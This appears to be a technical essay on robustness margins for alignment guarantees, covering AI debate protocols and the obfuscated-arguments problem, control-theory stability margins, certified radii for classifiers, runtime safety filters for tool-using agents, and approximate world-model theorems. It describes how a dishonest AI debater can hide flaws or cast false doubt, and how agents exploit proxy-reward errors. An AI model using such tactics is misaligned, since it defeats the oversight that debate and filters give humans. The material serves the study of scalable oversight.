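The guarantee from smoothed analysis holds even if an opponent chooses the original equations, as long as the noise is added afterwards and nobody selects among the results. If someone draws 1,000 noisy versions and keeps the most sensitive one, its condition number will typically be above 200,000. Smoothed analysis therefore gives little reassurance about a system that searches for inputs on which a method fails. A dishonest debater does this kind of search when she chooses which argument to present.

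### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI, Alice, answers a question and breaks her claim into subclaims. Another, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice then breaks that subclaim down further, and the two repeat this until a human can judge what remains.

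Beth Barnes (2020) reported in *Debate update* that, in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. She and her opponent, Bob, can both use a fast test to see that she is wrong. But no known fast method finds the factors, so Bob does not know which range to dispute.

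In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks one probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains if Bob's later probabilities, or the human's final judgment, differ from his earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true, and Alice has no reliable way to gain from his errors.

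Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them. Bob can deny the main claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false, but that he doesn't know which. He again gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true, which is only one percentage point from the truth, so an honest Alice has almost nothing to attack.

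### Stability as a condition number

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable. An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities cause an error of at most ρε in the main claim's probability. The correct probabilities here are 0 or 1, and the errors may be correlated. The smallest such ρ is a condition number for arguments, although it compares absolute errors instead of relative ones. This ρ is 100 for the argument that needs all 100 subclaims.

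ρ can be much smaller when the main claim depends on a majority of studies. For example, if 40 of 60 studies support a treatment and the main claim is true if more than 30 do, Bob has to cast doubt on at least 10 of the 40 to overturn it. He can assert that, with probability 4ε, a random 10 of the 40 are wrong. Each study is then wrong with probability ε, and the main claim is false with probability 4ε. He cannot do better, because if each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 40ε, so the probability that 10 or more are wrong is at most 4ε. Therefore, ρ is 4.

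If Bob is allowed to be off by 25 percentage points on every study, he can deny the main claim completely. The margin is therefore 1/ρ, just as a matrix's relative distance to the nearest singular matrix is the reciprocal of its condition number.

The definition in the paper's main text requires ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrink at every step. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, gives the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim leads to 95% confidence in the main claim. This can happen if the doubts are independent. But Bob could instead assert a 10% chance that all the subclaims are wrong together, which may put the main claim in 10% doubt too. Once we allow such correlated doubts, ρ is at least 1 for any claim that its subclaims could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee in their appendix,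 using a version of stability that allows correlated doubts and ρ above 1.

### What the guarantee costs

If an argument is stable and Bob's probabilities are consistent, an error of e in his probability for the main claim means that at least one subclaim's probability is wrong by e/ρ or more. Here ρ is the condition number of each step. An honest Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error. The condition numbers of successive steps multiply, so after d rounds the error may have shrunk to e/ρ^d. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes by a factor of ρ each round.

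Because the largest stake is fixed, the early stakes must be tiny, and an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1). With five rounds, that is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and about one in 16 billion for ρ = 50.

If Alice always gives wrong answers, her expected reward is at most a small amount η, which Bob can reduce by computing more. For honesty to earn her a higher reward, η must be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), and the bound on Bob's computation grows as 1/η². With five rounds, doubling ρ from 4 to 8 multiplies this bound by 4,096. The bound also has a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. For 60 studies this factor is about 10⁵⁴, so the theorem is useful only when each step has a few subclaims.

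An honest Alice may lose if no stable argument exists, but a dishonest Alice cannot profit on average either way. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) turn ρ into an explicit debate rule in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob randomly picks a subclaim to debate next, using probabilities from the calculation of ρ.

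In the example of the 60 studies, he picks one of the 40 that Alice says are supportive. If her main claim is false, at least 10 of those 40 are not supportive, so he finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4. Over d levels, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. This bound holds for every question, whereas the earlier protocol limits Alice's gains from lying only on average over questions.

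| Argument at each of three levels | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 60 of 60 studies support | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Majority needed, 40 of 60 support | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Majority needed, 32 of 60 support | 16 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Majority needed, 31 of 60 support | 31 | 1 in 29,791 |
| All 60 subclaims needed | 60 | 1 in 216,000 |

With ρ = 4, repeating the debate 300 times catches a lie with at least 99% probability. In the last row, the tree has exactly 216,000 questions at the bottom, so the debate saves nothing over checking them all.

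Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through questions and answers. If every step has a condition number of at least ρ and the bottom questions are all different, any such protocol that is right at least 99% of the time needs at least 0.98ρ^d judgments. They conclude that further progress requires assumptions about how human judgment works.

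*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a related way to check a single AI's answer, without a second debater, when the conclusion survives corruption of a small fraction of the judgments it depends on. Li and colleagues show that if this fraction is ε, then ρ is at most about 1/ε. In our example, where 40 of 60 studies are supportive, it takes 10 wrong judgments out of 60 to change the result, so ρ is at most about 6. The true value is lower, at 4, because Bob needs to check only the studies that Alice says are supportive.

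### Which questions have a small ρ?

Meta-analyses often include a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers drop each study in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this practice as a reason to think stability is a natural requirement. However, passing this check does not show that ρ is small. If 32 of 60 studies support a claim, dropping any one still leaves a majority, but ρ is 16.

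Mathematical proofs are a harder case. Barnes objected, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, that requiring errors to shrink excludes any argument where they accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Allowing ρ to exceed 1 admits these arguments, but debate then has no advantage on them. If we split a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, each split has ρ = 2, which compounds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so debate again saves nothing over checking every step.

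Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist when each judgment has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence, because a majority vote among them can be right even if some are wrong. But safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check. If 40 supporting studies all share a flaw that human judges overlook, the vote will confirm a false claim.

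A small ρ isn't sufficient either, because the guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer the subclaims correctly. In the same discussion, Irving pointed out that a mathematical re-encoding can give any problem plenty of independent evidence. Such a re-encoding may leave Alice unable to answer the subclaims correctly.

Nobody in that discussion reported measuring ρ on real arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. She suggested the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving said later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and his team hoped to look for it by running more studies with people and building datasets.

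Jacob Pfau proposed a debate over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so an honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) nevertheless relies on the stability assumption in outlining how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe.

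## Stability margins in control engineering and what carries over

Control theorists of the 1960s and early 1970s could prove that their controllers were optimal if their model of the machine was accurate enough, but few asked how accurate it had to be. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, describe how the field's main concern moved from optimality to robustness after 1975.

### Optimal controllers and their margins

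A *feedback* controller measures what a machine is doing and corrects it. Suppose our delivery cart drives along a road that slopes down from the middle to both sides. When the cart is x metres off centre, the slope pushes it outwards at x metres per second, and the controller steers it back at kx metres per second. The distance then changes at a rate of (1 − k)x, so the cart returns to the middle if k is greater than 1.

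The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) minimises the total of qx² + u² over time, where u is the steering correction and q sets how much staying centred matters compared with steering gently. For the cart, the best k is 1 + √(1 + q), so q = 3 gives k = 3. The LQR assumes that the controller has exact measurements of the machine's whole state. If it has only noisy measurements of part of the state, the optimal design is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) regulator. This adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements and a model of the machine. The controller then uses the estimate as if it were exact.

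The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which we can multiply the correction while the loop stays stable. If a worn motor delivers only a fraction m of the intended correction, the cart's distance changes at a rate of (1 − 3m)x, so the cart still returns for any m above 1/3, with no upper limit. The *phase margin* is the smallest extra lag that makes the loop unstable, measured as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle of oscillation. For the cart it is about 71°, which corresponds to a delay of 0.44 seconds.

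Every linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) with one input tolerates any gain above one half and any phase lag below 60°. A complex number g describes how one trip around the feedback loop changes the size and timing of a steady oscillation. If g equals −1 at some frequency, the oscillation sustains itself and the loop is on the verge of instability. In a 1964 paper, Rudolf Kalman proved that g is at least 1 away from −1 at every frequency in an LQR, and both limits follow from this result.

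A gain of m moves the critical point from −1 to −1/m, which is less than 1 away from −1 if m is above 1/2. A lag of φ moves it by 2 sin(φ/2), which is less than 1 if φ is below 60°. Within these limits, g cannot reach the new critical point.

In 1977 Safonov and Michael Athans proved the same margins for systems with several inputs, even if all the gains or all the phases are wrong at once. The guarantee requires the cost function to penalise each input separately. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, construct LQRs that violate this condition and become unstable after an arbitrarily small gain error in one input.

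### Doyle's counterexample

The LQR's margins raised the question of what margins an LQG regulator guarantees. The entire abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) is "There are none."

His example has two states, both of which grow if left alone:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

The prime marks a rate of change, u is the control, w is a random disturbance, and m is a gain the designer believes to be 1. The controller measures only x₁, with some noise. The designer chooses a weight q for errors in the state and assumes a strength σ for the disturbance. The optimal gains are f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter.

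The loop is stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive. The constant term is (1 + df) − mdf, which is about 18.9 − 17.9m when q and σ are both 1. At m = 1, the two large numbers nearly cancel, leaving 1. Raising m to 1.06 lowers the constant term to about −0.08, so a motor that is 6% too strong makes the loop unstable.

As q or σ grows, df grows and the tolerable increase in gain, 1/df, shrinks towards zero. Even when q and σ are small, the tolerable increase is below 1/16, because f and d are always above 4. The table gives the gains the loop tolerates when q is 1.

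| Design | Tolerated values of m |
|---|---|
| LQR, which sees both states | above 0.47 |
| LQG, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| LQG, σ = 10¹² | 0.90 to 1.0000002 |
| LQG, filter assumes that a disturbance of strength 10⁶ enters only x₂ | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| LQG, filter assumes that a disturbance of strength 10¹² enters only x₂ | 0.47 to 167 |

The regulator is the same in every row, so the filter destroys the margin. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the LQR's margins would carry over if the filter's internal model changed whenever the machine did. But a real filter keeps using its old model, so it miscalculates the effect of the controller's corrections.

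The last two rows show a remedy. The designer falsely specifies a huge disturbance entering where the control does, so the filter relies more on measurements and less on its model. The design is no longer optimal for the real noise, and the remedy works only for machines whose input we can stably reconstruct from their output. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design.

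In an earlier design study for the Trident submarine, an LQG controller had already made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that, in the study, the depth-keeping system became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit, which has the same effect as a drop in gain. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results and recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan attribute both failures to neglect of stability margins.

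### Sets of possible errors

American military specifications required gain and phase margins for aircraft but let engineers test one feedback loop at a time. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that such a test can miss how easily coupling between loops makes a system unstable. In their example, two channels each have their own feedback, but the second channel's command also affects the first channel, 50 times as strongly as the first channel's own command does. The system stays stable however much the gain of either loop, or of both, increases. But it becomes unstable if slightly more than 8% of the first command leaks into the second with its sign reversed.

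After 1975, control theorists began to specify a set of possible model errors and ask whether the feedback loop is stable for all of them. Their main tool was the *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames and Irwin Sandberg developed in the 1960s. We split the loop into a known part and an unknown part, and define the gain of each as the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If both parts are stable on their own and the product of their gains is below 1, the whole loop is stable. With a product of 0.8, for example, a disturbance of size 1 can build up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

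For the cart with k = 3, the unknown part is the motor's error as a fraction of the intended correction. The rest of the loop has a gain of 1.5, so the theorem guarantees stability if the error's gain is below 2/3. For a constant error, this guarantees stability for any m between 1/3 and 5/3. The lower limit is exact, but the upper one is stricter than necessary, since the cart stays stable however large m is. But the theorem also covers errors that vary with time or frequency, and we need to know only their size.

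Researchers are still weakening the theorem's premises. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that does not assume the feedback loop is well posed. In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026), Wang, Liu and Jiang prove a version for safety that needs a small-gain condition only near the boundary of the unsafe region.

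The small-gain theorem's limit can be far too strict when we know more about the errors than their size. In the two-channel example, the known part has a gain of about 14.5, so the theorem guarantees stability only for errors below about 7%. That limit is right if commands can leak between channels, but if each channel can err only in its own gain and phase, the limit is 200%.

In 1982 Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, µ, to use such knowledge. µ is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest destabilising error in a stated set. A condition number can similarly be the reciprocal of the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem. Here µ is about 14.5 if the set includes leaks and 0.5 if it does not.

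Robustness also limits performance. At each frequency, feedback leaves a fraction S = 1/(1 + g) of any disturbance and multiplies the motor's error by T = g/(1 + g). S and T always add up to 1. If the motor's error could be up to ten times the intended correction at some frequency, the small-gain theorem requires the size of T to be below 0.1 there. The size of S is then at least 0.9, so feedback removes at most 10% of the disturbance.

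Increasing one kind of robustness can also reduce another. If we raise the cart's k from 3 to 10, the lowest tolerable gain falls from 1/3 to 1/10 and the phase margin rises from 71° to 84°. But the longest tolerable delay falls from 0.44 to 0.15 seconds, because the cart reacts faster.

### Three steps for an alignment guarantee

To do the same for an alignment theorem, we name the set of possible errors, find the smallest one that breaks the conclusion, and report its size. We can do this for Marklund and colleagues' environment, where an agent should pass through an instrumental goal but may stay there instead. Suppose we want to conclude that the best policy for the proxy reward is not the worst policy for the true reward.

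The smallest error that breaks the conclusion, the margin, is about 1.1 if the proxy can be wrong only at the instrumental goal. If it can be wrong in all three states, the margin falls to about 0.55 in each, with the instrumental goal overrated and the other two states underrated. No smaller error is enough, because the best and worst policies differ by about 1.1 in reward per step, and an error of ε in every state can reduce the reward by at most 2ε per step.

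In harder problems, the upper limit from a counterexample and the lower limit from a proof usually differ, and it is best to report both.

### Certified radii for image classifiers

Researchers already compute margins for trained image classifiers. A *certified radius* is a distance within which no change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. The standard method, *randomized smoothing*, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer. Each copy has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. If the most common answer has probability p > 1/2, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

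The formula comes from a worst case. Among all classifiers that give the answer with probability p, the most fragile has a flat boundary σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. The answer remains the majority answer until the image reaches that boundary. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size.

A radius of 1.16 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Within this radius, they could all change by 0.003, which is less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps. Turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of about 17.

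The method also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. To save time, researchers often certify only a sample of images, such as the 500 ImageNet images in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

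*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and measures distance by the sum of the changes to all pixel values. The best earlier method it compares certifies 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. The paper claims 86.1% and 81.0% for its own method. But this method calculates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network, so its figures depend on another assumption that holds only approximately.

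### Language-model agents

Control-theoretic work on language-model agents is recent, and there is still little of it. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems that use language models to help control machines, and they call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. They suggest letting the model only set goals and limits for a conventional controller, and treating the model's mistakes as bounded disturbances. Stability would then follow from standard theory, but they call this "a design template, not a theorem", and someone still has to establish the bound for an actual model.

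Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, derive a stability condition for a system in which an AI agent retunes a controller, switches between controllers and waits for tools to respond. Without these activities, deviations would shrink at some rate γ. Each activity reduces this rate, and the system is stable if the total reduction is less than γ. An agent that takes longer to compute a decision must therefore switch controllers less often.

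In the paper's simulated example, two controllers are each stable on their own, but the theory requires an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The simulation became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. The example has only two state variables, and the paper acknowledges that the constants in the budget may be hard to verify for large language models.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep a toxicity score at least a chosen distance ε below its limit. Their method needs a smooth approximation of the real toxicity classifier. If the two scores never differ by more than η, the real score stays at least ε − η below the limit. They state that their guarantees apply to an idealised transformer that changes continuously from layer to layer, not to a deployed language model.

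The closest counterpart to the three steps is *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026). Baheri and Wei place a filter between an agent and its tools. The filter permits or blocks each type of action depending on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory. They use logs to measure how often each action led to each outcome, and then consider all the probabilities consistent with the logs. Over all these probabilities and every agent that obeys the filter, they calculate the highest risk of irreversible harm within T steps. The result still holds if someone replaces the language model, because it covers every agent that obeys the filter.

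These sets can be wide. Suppose there are 50 combinations of situation and action, each with three possible outcomes, one of them harmful. After 1,000 harmless uses of an action, the formula at 95% confidence still allows a 6.6% chance of harm per use. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 43,500 harmless uses.

The filter also depends on the yes-or-no facts capturing everything relevant about the past. Baheri and Wei let the designer declare a tolerance η for how much an action's outcome probabilities may vary with the rest of the history, which adds at most Tη/2 to the risk over T steps. With 20 steps and η = 0.01, the limit is 10 percentage points. They check the tolerance against logs, but logs contain no data on what would happen after histories that have never occurred.

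In tests, seven agents, six of them built on open-weight language models, had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes when run with the same filter. In a simulated file system, the method also handled a hazard that was absent from the logs, while a method that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified the system as safe and failed. However, the guarantee no longer holds if the engineers leave a possible outcome off their list.

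### Where the analogy fails

Control engineers usually start with a nominal model, such as an aircraft's equations of motion, and ask how far the real machine can depart from it and remain stable. We know every weight of a language model but have no comparable equations for how it behaves over a long task. *False Fixed Points* (2025) defines a stability index for systems whose feedback equations we know, but leaves the version for language models as a "future target" because nobody can read those equations off the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that an agent's stability also depends on the software that feeds results back to the model. A new tool or memory system could therefore invalidate a margin measured before the change.

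There is also no agreed way to measure how far an instruction to a language model has changed, and adding the word "not" can matter more than rewriting the whole page. For motors, engineers know roughly how much variation to expect from manufacture, age and wear, so they can tell that a gain margin of 6% is clearly too small.

The most serious difference is that an AI system may seek out the errors that break a guarantee. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that some small errors that would destabilise a loop in theory never occur in the physical system, and they suggest excluding these from the set. This is reasonable for a motor, which does not search for the leak between channels that would do the most damage. But an agent that optimises a proxy reward seeks out the proxy's errors, as in Cross and colleagues' example of the thin spike. We can exclude an error from the set only if the agent cannot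 reach or exploit it, and we cannot infer this from the error being rare in ordinary operation.

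## Replacing the perfect agent with a nearly optimal one

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, once asked whether anyone had proved approximate versions of *selection theorems*, which show that agents that perform well must have a particular structure. He hadn't seen anyone discuss them, but he thought they might be easy to prove, and he gave three examples:

- An agent whose bets differ by at least ε from the Kelly criterion, the betting rule that makes money grow fastest in the long run, almost surely falls behind an agent that follows the rule, at a rate that depends on ε.
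- An agent that satisfies weakened versions of the expected-utility axioms, one of which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, behaves roughly as if it maximised expected utility.
- An approximately optimal regulator is equivalent to something that approximately models its environment.

The betting result is easy in simple cases. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes a fraction f of her money on an even-money bet that she wins with probability 0.6. The logarithm of her money grows by an average of 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f) per bet, which is greatest at f = 0.2. At f = 0.25 the average growth is 0.0013 lower, so after 1,000 bets she typically has little more than a quarter of what she would have had with f = 0.2. For a small deviation ε from f = 0.2, the loss in growth per bet is about 0.52ε², so halving the deviation cuts the loss to about a quarter. The weaker conclusion that her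 money grows in the long run holds until f reaches about 0.39.

The closest thing Kwa had seen for the utility axioms was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. But researchers have since measured how coherent language models' preferences are.

The regulator example refers to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Even the exact theorem is weak. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the randomness of its environment has a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby call that policy a model, even if it takes the same action in every state.

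Later versions also have weak conclusions. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but other interpretations may fit equally well. In *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), the more a regulator simplifies a system's output, the more the theorem favours pairs of regulator and system that share a lot of information.

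The most developed answers to Kwa's question are theorems about *world models*, which predict how an environment responds to actions. These theorems assume that the agent has low regret across many tasks. Low regret at the start of one task would not be enough, as the example of the self-modifying cart showed.

### From optimal choices to a causal model

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and must still decide well after someone changes its environment. If the agent decides optimally after every change in a large set, its choices determine a causal model of everything that affects its reward, including which variables influence which others and how strongly.

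For example, suppose the delivery cart has to choose a road before it knows the weather. The short road is better by 0.15 − 0.45w, where w is the probability of a wet morning, so the best choice switches from short to long when w passes 1/3. If we wet the road ourselves with probability q, whatever the weather, an optimal cart switches when q passes 0.259. We can calculate from this threshold and the rewards that 10% of mornings are naturally wet.

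A cart with a regret of up to 0.01 may take either road when the two differ by no more than 0.01. It could therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.235 and q = 0.284, so our estimate of the natural rate could be wrong by up to 0.031. With a regret of up to 0.001, the error is at most 0.003. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the whole causal model also grows in proportion to it, so the result is stable. However, we can't detect the weakest causal links, because we can no longer distinguish their effects from zero.

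The theorem has some exceptions even for optimal agents, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but never their average. These exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, so almost no task has them. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Choosing a road for the cart doesn't change the weather, but most tasks with several steps violate this condition.

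### Reading probabilities off an agent's bets

Richens and colleagues (2025) instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *goal depth* is the largest number of subgoals in any of its sequences. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

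To find out what the cart's policy implies about the short road on wet mornings, we give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take the short road on the first day, and then arrive on time on at most k of ten wet-morning trips by the short road;
- take the long road on the first day, and then arrive on time on more than k of those ten trips.

The cart's first action reveals which way it has chosen. The goal has a depth of 21, with one subgoal for the first day and two for each trip.

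The true chance of arriving on time is 0.5, so the probability of more than four successes is 0.62 and the probability of more than five is 0.38. As we raise k from 0, a perfect cart therefore switches to "at most k" at k = 5, and we can conclude that the chance of arriving on time is between 0.45 and 0.55. A cart with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must switch at the same point, but from its choices we can conclude only that the chance is between 0.44 and 0.56.

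For the general bound, call the switching point k*. "At least k* successes" and "at most k* successes" must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or the agent would have failed too often. A version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of being t or more standard deviations above the average to 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below it. So k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes. Dividing by the number of trips gives an estimate P̂ of the true probability P, with

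|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.248 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

At any finite depth n, the bound allows some error in the model even if the agent is perfect, and making a fairly good agent perfect hardly improves the bound. An agent that fails up to 90% of the time must still have an accurate model if n is large enough.

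This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a fixed failure rate becomes much harder to meet as goals get deeper. Suppose the short road is on time on 50% of wet mornings, but a cart acts as if the figure were 55%. With 500 trips and k = 274, the cart bets on more than 274 successes. That happens only 1.4% of the time, so the cart's failure rate for this goal is nearly 99%. This small error in the model violates even the premise that δ is at most 0.9.

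The theorem gives little help to an overseer who wants to know whether an agent has learned about a rare catastrophe. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times that probability. Guaranteeing an error no larger than 0.001 would take a depth of more than 2,200. In a test with 49 attempts, even a perfect agent makes the same choices whether the probability is 0 or 0.014.

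The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. For goals that concern only the next state, an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is best, without knowing how likely any outcome is. Richens and colleagues prove that in this case we can learn nothing about any particular probability from the agent's choices.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tosses a coin between the two ways of achieving the goal, and then makes the trips, succeeds half the time. Since no agent can do better than always succeeding, the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most 0.5, even though its choices carry no information about P. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a random agent's choices still determine a model if δ is below 0.5, but with a weaker error bound. For P =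 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bounds are about 0.70, 0.12 and 0.03 at depths of 10, 100 and 1,000. The bound at depth 10 is uninformative, because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. With 50 trips, Richens and colleagues' goal combines all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas his goals need to combine only two.

### Agents that violate the premise

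Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. An agent chooses, for example, between ten successes in a row and k failures in a row. If the probability of success, P, is 0.8, ten successes have a probability of 0.107, one failure has a probability of 0.2, and two failures have a probability of 0.04. The agent therefore switches to the ten successes at k = 2, and the procedure estimates P at 0.79.

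The agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. For every amount of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The mean errors show that the procedure still recovered useful models.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
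|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error up to a depth of about 100 and hardly at all after that, probably because the agents' own knowledge was limited. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly, each of the 100 state-action pairs occurs about 100 times. An estimate from 100 observations of an outcome with probability 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error that remains.

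Richens and colleagues also compared agents by the greatest goal depth at which their average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of this depth, as in the theorem's bound. But agents with more training could handle deeper goals and also had better models, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The experiment shows that the procedure can work when the worst-case premise fails badly. It does not test whether capable agents develop world models on their own. Although the procedure used only the agents' choices, Richens and colleagues had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The agents also planned perfectly by their own models. An agent that plans badly could know much more about its environment than can be recovered from its choices, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They also stress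 that their theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### From worst-case to average regret

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem that is closer to the experiment. It requires only a low average failure rate, δ̄, over all transitions and all values of k, and it allows random choices. For m attempts at each transition, one version of the bound on the mean error is

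1.73/√m + 1.5δ̄ + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

With δ̄ = 0.1, the middle term is 0.15 no matter how deep the goals are. Other versions of the bound reduce the factor of 1.5, but never below 1. Under the worst-case premise, the error instead shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper.

The cart that overestimates the short road at 55% shows that a better proof could not remove this limit. With 500 trips, it bets wrongly at only 25 of the 501 possible values of k. Its average failure rate is below 4%, although it fails almost completely at the worst value. With more trips, the share of wrong bets and the error in its model both stay near 5%. An average-case premise is easier to test and satisfy, but under that premise deeper goals can no longer compensate for an agent's mistakes.

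The conclusion also covers only the average error. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With a mean error of 0.01, the model could be completely wrong about 20 of them, and these could be the ones that matter most, as with Cross and colleagues' thin spikes.

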